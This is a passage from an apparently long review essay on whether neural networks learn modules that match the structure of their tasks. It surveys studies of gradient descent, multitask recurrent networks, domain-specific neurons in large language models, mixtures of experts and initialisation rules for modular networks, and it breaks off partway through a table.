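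Gradient descent can therefore favour reuse, which seems to contradict the duplicated adders that Csordás and colleagues found. One important difference is that Saxe and colleagues supplied the gates, whereas the double-addition networks had to learn how to send both pairs of numbers through the same adder.

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn their own gates. They used ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. The network had to report properties of objects in three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. An obvious modular solution has one group of neurons for the shared properties and one for each context.

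In the trained network, however, one group of neurons was active in all three contexts, and each of three other groups was active in two. No neuron was specific to a single context. Each group produced some errors, which the others corrected. Jarvis and colleagues prove that this arrangement learns faster than any other that a ReLU network with one hidden layer could implement on the task. With four or five contexts, each of the context-dependent groups was active in all contexts but one. Adding a second hidden layer did not produce separate modules either, and the first layer still served every context.

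This is stronger evidence than the linear theory provides that learning speed can lead a network away from one module per part. The network is still organised, because the overlapping groups have a regular structure and share what they learn. The analysis depends on describing the network with only a few groups. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that a description with many groups would be as hard to interpret as the original neurons.

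### The same fault in image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, reached a similar conclusion using different mathematics. They analysed kernel models, whose internal features stay fixed while training changes only how the model combines them. For example, a model might have to learn a hidden value for each of several symbols and add the values of any two. It can learn a contribution for each symbol, but also one for each pair it has seen. Like the position markers, the pair contributions help the model fit the training examples, but it has none for new pairs.

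Gradient descent in these models finds the solution with the smallest total squared weight, which tends to draw on both kinds of contribution. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, the model's answers for new pairs were only two-thirds of the correct sums, a shortfall they call a memorization leak.

They then trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on versions of the task that used pairs of images. The networks' answers for new pairs were again too small, and training on a larger range of pairs reduced the error, as the theory predicted. In another task, a context signal determined which of two features mattered. When the context alone could predict two-thirds of the training answers, the networks relied on it and scored below chance on new combinations.

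These experiments make it more plausible that the mechanism operates in ordinary image networks. But they concern generalisation, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not look for modules inside the networks or test large language models. In a 410-million-parameter language model, *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) found that "winner" neurons received more than twice the gradient of "loser" neurons, but the winners' weights did not change correspondingly more. The theories of learning speed assume that a larger gradient produces a larger change in the weights, so they may not apply directly to such a model.

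Lehman and Stanley instead attribute the scarcity of well-organised networks to their rarity among the networks that solve a given problem. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different expectations. If learning speed determines which solution training finds, a solution whose modules match the task should appear regularly wherever it is the fastest to learn, even if such solutions are rare.

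### When modules prevent one another from learning

The networks described so far found a solution, though not always the modular one. Glasmachers showed that joint training can also fail to find any solution, even when each module is easy to train separately.

In Glasmachers's first experiment, a module received one of ten symbols, passed it through four hidden neurons and had to return the same symbol. It had only 94 weights and learned the task easily. He then placed several modules in a chain and trained them together on the final output. Each added module multiplied the training needed by roughly ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not solved the task after a billion gradient computations.

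Glasmachers attributes the failure mainly to the learning signal. The gradient for each module depends on the weights of the other modules, so it is of little use while those weights are still random.

He found the same problem when he added these modules to a network that recognised handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy. One extra module reduced accuracy slightly and lengthened training. With two, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all the digits, and with four, learning failed completely. The four-module version still failed when it started from a well-trained digit recogniser, because the added modules began with random weights.

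The task in the second experiment divided more naturally. A simulated robot had to plan five moves across a small grid. One module learned to predict the results of actions, and the other used those predictions to choose the moves. When trained together, the two modules learned successfully in only 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot settled on turning in place, which avoided penalties but never got it to the goal. Either module learned reliably if the other was already trained, or if it received suitable data from another source.

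Glasmachers calls his examples "somewhat contrived", and the chain is poor evidence about ordinary networks because its modules do nothing useful and each forces the signal through a narrow layer. The much deeper ResNet-110 that Csordás and colleagues examined trained successfully, helped by shortcut connections that carry signals past some of its layers. The chain also has a high error, whereas the networks in the earlier experiments usually performed well even though their structure didn't match the task's.

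The robot is closer to those cases. Its planner depends on accurate predictions, and its predictor depends on the planner exploring enough of the grid, much as a router and its modules depend on each other early in training. But the robot fails partly because it explores too little, and its two modules learned from different signals, the predictor from the observed results of moves and the planner from predicted rewards. Glasmachers suggests training the predictor first, on random moves, and then the planner. That works here because he already knew how to divide the task and could train the predictor without the planner.

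## The case that matching structure emerges without help

The arithmetic networks that Csordás and colleagues trained had only one or two operations to learn. Researchers who expect modules to emerge unaided argue that the result should be different when one network has to do many tasks well. If the same neurons serve unrelated tasks, training on one task disturbs the others, so gradient descent should gradually assign different tasks to different neurons, even without a router, built-in modules or a penalty that favours modularity.

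The idea comes partly from neuroscience. In the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019), Guangyu Robert Yang recalls that he and his colleagues at New York University wanted to know why the brain has several areas. They guessed that anything that performs many tasks has to specialise.

### Twenty tasks in one network

Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and their colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks at once, most of them borrowed from animal experiments. The network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus in one task and in the opposite direction in its "anti" version. In other tasks it had to remember a direction through a delay or choose the stronger of two stimuli. All the tasks used the same stimulus inputs and outputs, and a separate rule input identified the current task.

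To find which neurons served which tasks, the researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied across all the stimuli in each of the 20 tasks. A neuron that responds identically to every stimulus has zero variance and carries no information about the stimuli. The researchers then divided each neuron's 20 variances by the largest one. A neuron with a variance of 0.4 in a memory task, 0.1 in an anti task and 0 elsewhere would have the profile 1, 0.25 and eighteen zeros. A clustering algorithm grouped neurons with similar profiles and found about 15 groups in a network of 256 recurrent neurons.

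The researchers then lesioned each group by setting its outgoing connections to zero. One group was specialised for the anti tasks. Another was active both in simple decisions and in decisions that required remembering the first stimulus. The groups therefore corresponded to steps shared by several tasks rather than to whole tasks.

Two of the decision tasks presented the same pair of signals and differed only in which signal the network had to ignore. The network had a separate group of neurons for each task and a third group that served both. Removing the shared group made it worse at all the decision tasks. Removing either task's own group made it fail at that task but still perform the other, which is the double dissociation that neuroscientists look for. This separation appeared even though the network could have connected every neuron to every other.

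The result did not hold for every network. Yang and his colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings, and the result depended most on the activation function, which turns each neuron's input into its output. More than 80% of networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, formed more than five groups. Neither function produces negative outputs or has an upper limit. About 80% of networks with tanh or rectified tanh, which level off for large inputs, had only two groups, the fewest the algorithm could return. The researchers could not explain the difference.

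### The same ring for several tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) offered an explanation in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* by studying how the activity of such networks changes over time. They looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that don't change while the input is constant. A ring of fixed points can store a direction because the stimulus pushes the activity toward one place on the ring, and the activity stays there after the stimulus has gone. Driscoll and colleagues call structures like this dynamical motifs.

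To test whether tasks A and B use the same motif, they blended the inputs of the two tasks,

u = (1 − α)u_A + αu_B,

raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and located the fixed points at every step. If a ring moves smoothly from its position in task A to its position in task B, the tasks share it. A sudden jump suggests two different motifs but does not prove it, because some other path between the inputs might have been smooth. In a network that had learned to respond either toward or away from a remembered stimulus, both tasks used a single ring.

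Driscoll and colleagues then trained networks on 15 tasks and grouped the neurons by their activity in each step of each task. When they silenced the group for delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. They also compared trained networks with untrained ones, which studies in this area often fail to do. Across 48 combinations of settings, trained networks were closer to one another than to untrained networks in terms of which steps they treated as similar. The grouping therefore came from learning, not merely from the inputs or the architecture.

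Tanh networks had similar groups, but these were patterns of activity spread across many neurons. Driscoll and colleagues attribute this to the range of the activation function. Motifs that might interfere with each other need separate patterns of activity, and if activity cannot be negative, the easiest way to separate them is to use different neurons. The earlier method missed the groups in tanh networks because it examined neurons one at a time. Saha and colleagues' work on joint activity supports the same conclusion.

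These networks reused what they had learned, while the networks with duplicated adders did not. Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks nearly ten times larger, without noise, and to their surprise the tasks still shared motifs, so size doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that all their tasks had the same inputs and outputs, which meant a shared ring needed none of the routing that a shared adder would have.

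The strongest evidence of reuse came from an experiment in which Driscoll and colleagues taught trained networks a new task, responding away from a remembered stimulus. They froze each network and adjusted only the weights from a new rule input. A network that had already learned one memory task and one "anti" task, which requires responding away from a stimulus, learned the new task about as fast as a network that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond away from a stimulus were much slower or failed.

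*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice, and found that the division also followed the demands of the tasks. The networks used largely the same patterns of activity for four of the tasks. They used a nearly separate set for the fifth, in which they had to remember the options because these were presented one after another.

### Steps that nobody labelled

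In all these experiments, an input identified the task. In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick asked whether networks also separate the steps of a single task when no input distinguishes them. In one of their tasks, a network sees four images and must pick the odd one out. The other three satisfy two conditions, for example that one shape lies inside another and that two shapes touch. The network could check each condition separately and combine the results, or compare whole images with learned templates.

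To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers used weight masks, as Csordás and colleagues had. They first kept only the weights needed to check one condition, then removed those weights from the full network. If the network checks the conditions separately, it should be able to check only that condition in the first case and only the other in the second.

Vision and language models often passed this test, although nothing in their training rewarded modularity. Results varied with architecture and task, and pretrained language models separated the steps more consistently. This is stronger evidence of separation than Csordás and colleagues found between adding and multiplying, but it doesn't bear on their evidence against reuse, because the test only detects separate weights for different conditions.

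### Four kinds of reasoning in language models

A large language model learns grammar, arithmetic and reasoning about people from one objective, predicting the next piece of text. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six such models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters each. None was a mixture of experts, so no router sent different inputs to different parts of the network.

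The researchers assembled 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. Each task consisted of pairs of problems that were almost identical but had different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For every neuron in the models' feedforward layers, they calculated

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂m/∂z,

where z is the neuron's activity and m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the alternative. The score estimates how much the answer would change if the neuron behaved as it does on the other problem. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". A neuron that detects the plural but has no influence on the verb has a slope ∂m/∂z near zero, so it scores low.

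For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 457 and two in different domains about 117. Random lists of this length would share about two, so even tasks in different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance.

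The researchers then ablated the neurons most important for one task while the model worked on another, replacing their activity with what it would have been on the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
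|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

All six models showed the pattern. It was clearest for language and weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant. The method produces large effects because it actively pushes the model toward the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activity in one 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points in physical reasoning, compared with 0.6 points in other domains.

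Separation was also concentrated in the most influential neurons. Among the top 5% of neurons, rather than the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Ablating that many neurons in the 32-billion-parameter model lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and by almost 17 points outside it. These models seem to have small specialised cores within a much larger set of neurons that many tasks use.

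Han and colleagues attribute the cores to interference. To predict a word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to parse the sentence, work out a suspect's motive and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represented all of this, the signals would interfere, and learning about one kind of problem would damage what the model had learned about another. A common explanation for specialisation in the brain is that it saves energy, but these models specialised even though nothing in their training penalised activity, so energy costs are not necessary for specialisation. Interference remains a hypothesis, because the study compared finished models and did not vary how much their tasks interfered.

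### Whose domains are they?

The four domains come from neuroscience, so the researchers might have found them only because they were looking for them. Han and colleagues checked this by using an algorithm to group the tasks by shared neurons, without the domain labels. Its groups closely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. However, the researchers had set the algorithm to produce exactly four groups.

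Tasks in a domain also have similar wording, but grouping them by the meaning of their prompts, using a model that compares sentences, scored only 0.39. The domain still helped to predict shared neurons after controlling for similar prompts. These checks did not account for similar answers. Most of the arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, and Han and colleagues measured the neurons just before the answer. Neurons that only help the model produce numbers could therefore appear on the lists for all of those tasks, even if the calculations took place elsewhere.

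The method might also find groups in any network, so Han and colleagues compared the results with those from GPT-2, a much smaller and older language model. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks but got only 3 to 9% of the problem pairs right in the other domains, where guessing would get 25%. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains, but most of this difference disappeared when the researchers excluded the language tasks. They conclude that the division depends on the network being able to do the tasks.

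GPT-2 is a weak control for that conclusion because it is a trained model. It also preferred the same answer to both versions of most reasoning problems, so attribution had little to trace. Running the analysis on the six models with random weights would show directly how much of the grouping comes from the prompts and the method. Driscoll and colleagues made that kind of comparison for their small networks, but Han and colleagues did not.

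Han and colleagues also argue that modules may be a general principle of intelligent systems, because brains and language models developed them independently. But the models learned from text by people, who tend to write about grammar, physics and feelings in different ways. This makes the two cases less independent than the evolution of wings in birds and bats.

Even if the four domains are real, they are much broader than the parts of a task in most earlier experiments. Addition and multiplication both belong to formal reasoning, so the study's main comparison does not test whether they have separate modules. Finding that two tasks share neurons also does not prove that the model reuses a computation, since those neurons may do something different in each task.

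### Many tasks in a small network

Whether modules form may also depend on the size of the network. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained recurrent networks on memory, decision and classification tasks. When they limited network size, more tasks led to more modularity. In some experiments, connections formed during learning instead of being present from the start, and Wu and Gu attribute modularity to this growth together with the demands of the tasks.

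In *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared networks that learned a single task, many tasks at once, or many tasks one after another. Learning many tasks produced more modular networks than learning one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity to represent them. Learning them one after another produced the most modular networks, which also kept performing well after the researchers removed some of their connections. The networks shaped by tasks resembled brains more closely in the clustering and length of their connections than networks shaped only by spatial constraints did.

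This supports the view that a task's demands can shape a network's structure, but only partly supports the claim that no special pressure is needed. Having too little capacity for its tasks puts pressure on a network, and growing connections departs from ordinary training. More modular wiring also doesn't necessarily match the task better. Mittal and colleagues found that their routers matched the rules less well as the number of rules increased.

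Training on one task after another does not always separate functions. When Yang and his colleagues trained networks sequentially, using a technique that protected the weights important for earlier tasks, the neurons' responses were more mixed across tasks than in networks that learned all the tasks together. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys showed a similar mixture. This result and that of Wu and colleagues can both be true, because Wu's group studied the networks' structural organisation, while Yang's group studied what single neurons responded to.

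### The representation a network starts from

Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, show that whether a network learns modules can depend on conditions before training. In a context-dependent task, the correct response to the same stimulus changes with the context. A network may have to sort objects by colour in one context and by shape in another. A modular network might use some neurons for colour decisions and others for shape decisions.

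In Johnston and Fusi's experiments, the solution a network learned depended on the geometry of its initial representation. Each input produces a pattern of activity, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The geometry is the arrangement of these points. Specialised neurons emerged only from a particular starting geometry. From others, the network learned either an unstructured solution or one in which the contexts had separate patterns of activity but shared neurons. Johnston and Fusi call the latter implicitly modular. Networks with this solution generalised to new stimuli without further training, as did those with specialised neurons.

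*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* suggests that matching structure also depends on how much training changes the hidden layers. In "rich" learning the hidden features change substantially to suit the task, while in "lazy" learning they stay close to where they started and training mostly changes how the network combines them. Large initial weights tend to produce lazy learning. In convolutional networks trained on a context-dependent task with pictures of trees, rich learning gave the two contexts separate patterns of activity in the middle layers. After lazy learning, none of the hidden layers had representations that reflected the task. Saxe and colleagues' networks also needed small initial weights to learn a shared path.

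A network can learn a task with cleanly separate parts without developing specialised neurons. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks that had to remember two independent signals. With ordinary training, individual neurons responded to mixtures of the two. Two groups of neurons with different functions emerged only after the researchers added a term to the training objective to reduce the information the groups shared.

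## Learning algorithms designed to find the task's modules

When ordinary training does not produce modules that match the task, researchers can change the training procedure. They either replace the error function with one that favours specialised modules, or use the data to estimate what each module should do before ordinary training begins.

### Experts that compete

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues changed the error function to avoid the interference that slows learning when one network has to perform different sub-tasks on different occasions. Their system has several small networks, called experts, and a gating network, which acts as the router. All the experts receive the same input, and the gating network gives each expert i a share pᵢ, with the shares adding up to 1.

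Earlier systems of this kind blended the experts' outputs oᵢ and compared the blend with the desired output d. For a single output, the error was

E = (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)².

To reduce this error, each expert has to cancel the error the others leave. Suppose the correct answer is 5, expert A outputs 4, expert B outputs 8, and each has a share of one half. The blend is 6, which is too high, so gradient descent lowers both outputs. That moves B toward 5 but moves A, the better expert, away from it. Hinton's lecture slides *Mixtures of Experts* illustrate this situation to show why averaging discourages specialisation. The experts learn to correct one another, and many end up contributing to every example.

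Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the gating network as choosing one expert at random, with probability pᵢ. Each expert then has to produce the whole answer, and the average squared error is

E = Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)².

This version worked, but another gave better results:

E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²).

Here each expert's output is the centre of a bell curve, and E is, apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system assigns to the correct answer. That probability is high if one expert with a large share is close to the answer, however wrong the others are. The slope for each expert is

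∂E/∂oᵢ = −hᵢ(d − oᵢ), where hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−½(d − oⱼ)²).

The factor hᵢ measures how well expert i fits the example compared with the other experts. Here, A misses by 1 and B by 3, so h is 0.98 for A and 0.02 for B. The table shows the direction and relative size of the change each error produces.

| Error | Change to A, now at 4 | Change to B, now at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended output | −1 | −1 |
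| Average of separate errors | +1 | −3 |
| Likelihood | +0.98 | −0.05 |

With the average of separate errors, both experts' outputs move toward 5, but B's moves faster because it is further away. With the likelihood error, A receives almost all the training on this example and B hardly changes, so B can learn from examples that suit it better. The gating network learns from the same comparison, changing its score for each expert in proportion to hᵢ − pᵢ, which is +0.48 for A and −0.48 for B.

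All the weights still learn together by gradient descent, and only the definition of the error changes. The modular networks of Mittal and colleagues, whose routers matched the rules poorly, output a weighted sum of their modules' answers. They therefore had the coupling between modules that Jacobs and colleagues had identified three decades earlier, and this coupling may partly explain the poor match.

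### What the experts divided

Jacobs and colleagues tested the likelihood error on recordings of 75 speakers saying four vowels. The inputs were two formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. The vowels formed two pairs, and the members of each pair overlapped. Each expert could draw only one straight boundary between vowels, so no single expert could do the whole task well.

At first the gating network gave every expert an equal share, and all of them moved toward the same compromise boundary. Then small differences grew, and the experts separated. In one run, one expert learned to distinguish the first pair of vowels, while two others together drew a slightly curved boundary between the second pair.

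The mixtures needed about half as much training as ordinary networks of similar size but were no more accurate. A mixture of four experts took an average of 1,124 passes through the data, compared with 2,209 for a network with six hidden neurons. Test accuracy was 90% for every system.

In every run, only two or three of the four or eight experts were active, and the rest had shares of almost zero. This would look like partial collapse by the measures used in later studies, but here the active experts were enough to divide the task. Idle modules are a problem only when an active module has to handle several parts of the task that should be separate.

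Nowlan and Hinton ran a harder test with ten vowels in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*. Mixtures made fewer errors than single networks, including on new speakers. With formants as the only input, the mixture misclassified 15.1% of new speakers' vowels and the single network 23.3%.

How the mixture divided the task depended on its gating network's input. When the input was the formants alone, the experts tended to divide the vowels by tongue position. When it was the speaker's identity, they roughly divided the speakers into men, women and children. In a typical mixture, one expert handled 84% of the men and another 87% of the children, while the women were spread over several experts. Both divisions reflect real structure in speech, and Nowlan and Hinton partly chose which one the system would find when they chose the gating network's input.

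### Experts have to differ before the router can learn

Jacobs and colleagues showed that competition can divide a task, but they did not prove when it will. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, gave a proof for a task with hidden groups of inputs. Each group c has its own function f_c, and all the groups also depend on a shared function g, multiplied by a number s_c that differs between groups. These numbers add up to zero. With two groups, for instance, the correct answers might be

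y = f₁ + g for the first group and y = f₂ − g for the second.

When a plain network is trained on both groups, examples from the first push its weights toward g, and examples from the second push them away by almost the same amount. The remaining signal is much weaker than the signals from f₁ and f₂.

The proof follows how closely each neuron's weights point in the direction that a function depends on. With d inputs, this alignment starts at around 1/√d. For a group's own function, it grows at a rate proportional to

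(alignment)^(k−1),

where k depends on the shape of the function and a higher k means a weaker signal at the start. For the shared function, the near-cancellation raises the exponent by one. With 200 inputs, that makes the initial growth about 14 times slower, ignoring constants. By the time the shared function could have an effect, the neurons have aligned with the groups' own functions. Kawata and colleagues prove for one version of the task that the plain network's neurons then never align with the shared one.

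A mixture of experts can learn the task if it is trained in four phases. The experts train first, while the router is still neutral. By chance, each expert starts slightly closer to one group's function, and training increases this small advantage. The router trains next, using the differences between the experts to learn to tell the groups apart. The experts then start again from random weights and learn only from the examples that the router sends them, so the contributions of g no longer cancel. The last phase fits the experts' output weights to the data.

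This avoids the deadlock between routers and modules that Rosenbaum and colleagues described, because random starting weights are enough to make the experts differ if they first train for long enough. There must also be more experts than groups, so that every group is likely to have at least one expert that starts closer to it than to any other group.

In a simulation with two groups and eight experts, the router learned to separate the groups, and the experts then learned both their own group's function and the shared one. This took 3.5 million steps in the first phase and 10 million in the third. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not test the theorem exactly. Its functions had k = 3, whereas the proofs assume an even k, and the proof that the plain network fails also assumes that k is at least 5. The staged procedure also differs greatly from the joint training most people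 use.

*Modular Networks* used a less rigid schedule, expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which modules best explain each example and training the modules and router on those assignments. Kirsch and colleagues avoided collapse without penalising uneven use of the modules, but only if they took many training steps between updates to the assignments.

### How much data the right modules could save

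In these systems the router divides the examples among modules. Other tasks have parts that are all active at once, so the network has to divide each input. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied such tasks in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. They asked how much data a network needs when its modules match the task. Because earlier work had shown that modular networks often fail to find these modules, they then designed a learning rule to find them.

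The correct output in their tasks is a sum,

y(x) = f₁(U₁ᵀx) + f₂(U₂ᵀx) + … + f_k(U_kᵀx).

The input x contains m numbers. Each table of weights Uᵢ, called a projection, reduces them to a smaller set of b numbers, and the function fᵢ depends only on these b numbers. If b is 1, each part of the task depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. A modular network has the same form, with learned projections and a small sub-network in place of each function.

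This form could reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose learning a function of one variable requires samples at ten points. Learning an arbitrary function of six variables then requires a grid of a million points. If the function is a sum of six one-variable functions, and the learner knows which variable each depends on, the learner has to estimate only about 60 values.

Boopathy and colleagues base their theorem on a simplified model in which the output is a linear combination of many random features and the network approximates it with a limited number of parameters. They derive the expected error on new data from the number of training examples, the number of parameters and the input dimension m. The number of examples needed to generalise grows exponentially with m for a monolithic network, but does not depend on m for a modular network that matches the task.

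The second result holds under certain conditions. If the task has d outputs, the training data contain dn output values, and dn must be larger than p. The proof also assumes that p is larger than mb, which is the number of weights in one projection. Together these conditions require

dn > p > mb, and therefore n > mb/d.

With one output, 100 inputs and modules that each use one weighted sum, the theorem applies only when there are more than 100 examples. The minimum data required for the guarantee therefore grows linearly rather than exponentially with the dimension.

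The model predicts several trends in real networks. Boopathy and colleagues trained networks on sums of sine waves and found, as predicted, that changing the number of waves had little effect on the error, and that the error rose less than proportionally with the input dimension. They also found double descent, in which the error on new data rises and then falls as a network gets larger.

But the theorem treats the network as linear in its parameters, and a real modular network is not, because its projections and sub-networks are multiplied together or nested inside one another. The learning rule addresses the problem that gradient descent may never find the right projections in such a network.

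### Finding what each module should receive

The rule searches for good projections before ordinary training starts. It begins with one module and a candidate projection Û, and applies Û to every training input. A fixed set of features then describes each projected input, and the features of all n inputs form the rows of a table Φ. The module fits the training outputs y exactly if it has weights θ such that

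Φθ = y.

When there are more features than examples, many choices of θ satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest total squared weight is

θ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y.

Writing K for ΦΦᵀ, its squared size is

θᵀθ = yᵀK⁻¹ΦΦᵀK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y.

This number is the score for the projection. Small weights generally mean a smooth, simple function, so a low score means the outputs are easy to explain from what the module receives. A high score means the module needs large weights to fit the data, and these amplify tiny differences between inputs.

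Each entry of K is the similarity of two inputs after projection, computed by a function called a kernel. With only two examples, each with similarity 1 to itself and s to the other, the score is 2/(1 + s) if both outputs are 1, and 2/(1 − s) if one is 1 and the other is −1.

Suppose the correct output depends on an object's size, not its colour. For two large objects of different colours, which both have the output 1, a projection onto size might give a similarity of 0.9 and a score of 1.05, while a projection onto colour might give a similarity of 0.1 and a score of 1.82. The scores differ more for a large and a small object of the same colour, which have outputs of 1 and −1. Projecting onto size might then give a similarity of 0.1 and a score of 2.22, while projecting onto colour might give a similarity of 0.9 and a score of 20. The better projection brings together inputs with the same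 output and separates inputs with different outputs.

The score changes smoothly with the projection, so gradient descent can lower it:

Û ← Û + η yᵀK⁻¹(∂K/∂Û)K⁻¹y.

The weights θ don't appear in this step because the score is always based on the best θ for the current projection. This avoids training the projection through a module that has not yet learned anything, which Glasmachers had found can cause modules trained together to fail.

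Boopathy and colleagues repeat the search for each module and use the resulting projections as starting weights. They then train the whole network by ordinary gradient descent on the error of its final output. Their rule is therefore a way to initialise a network, and it depends on gradient descent staying near the solution the search found.

### Better starting weights, better generalisation

On the sine-wave task, a modular network with ordinary training generalised worse than a monolithic network, even though the modular architecture matched the form of the task. The modular network generalised better with the new rule. The difference came from the starting weights, which supports Mittal and colleagues' view that a modular architecture is not enough.

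A nonlinear variant of the task gave a different ranking. The error on new data was 1.302 for the monolithic network, 0.555 for the modular network with ordinary training and 0.393 for the modular network with the new rule. The rule reduced the modular network's error by 29%, but the modular architecture alone accounted for about four-fifths of the total improvement over the monolithic network. The rule's benefit therefore varies considerably, even between related tasks.

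The researchers also used images. In Compositional CIFAR-10, each input combines several CIFAR-10 photographs, and the network has to classify all of them. Boopathy and colleagues report accuracy on unfamiliar combinations and on noisy images:

| Network | New combinations | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 42.56% | 39.47% |
| Modular, ordinary training | 45.26% | 43.07% |
| Modular, new rule | 49.90% | 46.95% |

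On new combinations, the architecture raised accuracy by 2.7 points and the rule added another 4.6. The gains are useful, but accuracy stayed below 50%, far lower than one might expect from the contrast between exponential and constant data requirements.

Better accuracy could have causes other than a better match, so Boopathy and colleagues compared the learned projections with the true ones in the sine task. The rule's projections were much more similar to the true projections than those of modular networks with random starting weights were. In a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, the rule's projections also cluster around the true ones. Such maps can distort distances, but the direct measure of similarity supports the same conclusion. This is better evidence of a match than most studies of accuracy provide, because the researchers knew the task's parts exactly.

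The rule requires a lot of prior knowledge. It assumes that the modules' outputs are added together, so it excludes tasks where one module's output is the input to another. Someone also has to choose a kernel that suits the problem, and Boopathy and colleagues used different kernels for sine waves and images. If the kernel treats the wrong inputs as similar, a low score no longer identifies a useful projection.

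The researchers also chose the number of modules. For the sine task they used five modules for every true component, which gave the search several chances to find each component but ruled out a strict one-to-one match. For the images they used 32 modules that shared their weights. Sharing makes sense because recognising a photograph is the same job wherever it appears in the input, but it means the researchers built in the reuse that networks in other experiments failed to learn.

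In practice, the rule's performance still depended on the input dimension. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* reports that the number of samples needed to discover modular structure from data still grew exponentially with the task's dimension. The theorem describes the benefit of having modules that match the task, but it may not account for all the samples needed to find them.

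### Learning how the parts connect

More recent work relaxes the assumption that a task is a simple sum. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) presents *LeWi*, a method that learns which parts of a network should connect, aiming to predict well from fewer examples. Its benchmark, CSFRBench, generates tasks from computation graphs, which specify how intermediate results combine into the final answer. The graph varies between tasks and is hidden from the learner. The researchers keep the graph and all the intermediate values, so they can test whether a network that needs less data also matches the task's structure better. Earlier experiments often measured only data efficiency or only the match to the task.

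*Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) finds the modules by training on a family of tasks built from the same components in different orders. The modules learn the components, while a gating network learns which components tend to follow one another. In two abstract domains, this joint training recovered both the true modules and the statistics of their order. The system could then handle a new task by inferring which sequence of modules fitted it, without changing any weights. A family of tasks gives more information than a single task about where one component ends and another begins, because each component recurs in different surroundings.

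### Competition inside an ordinary layer

In August 2026, Rossigneux and Haroun published Sparse Competitive Modules, a method that divides a layer of an ordinary image classifier into modules and makes them compete for inputs. It requires neither a family of tasks nor a description of the task's form.

In the simplest version, the method divides a layer of 512 neurons into four modules of 128. It measures the strength of a module's response to an image as the square root of the sum of its neurons' squared activities. The module with the strongest response stays active and the method sets the others to zero, so no separate router is needed. Only the active module in that layer learns from the classification error.

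Left alone, this competition would probably collapse in the same self-reinforcing way as a learned router. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore convert the response strengths into probabilities q and add two terms to the training objective:

L = L_task + α[average H(q) − H(average q)].

H is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are even and low when one dominates. The first term in the brackets favours giving one module most of the probability for each image, while the second favours equal use of the modules over a batch of images. The strength α was 0.1 in most experiments.

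Consider two images and two modules, with entropy in natural units:

| Probabilities for image 1; image 2 | Average entropy | Entropy of the average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1); (0.1, 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.69 | −0.37 |
| (0.9, 0.1); (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
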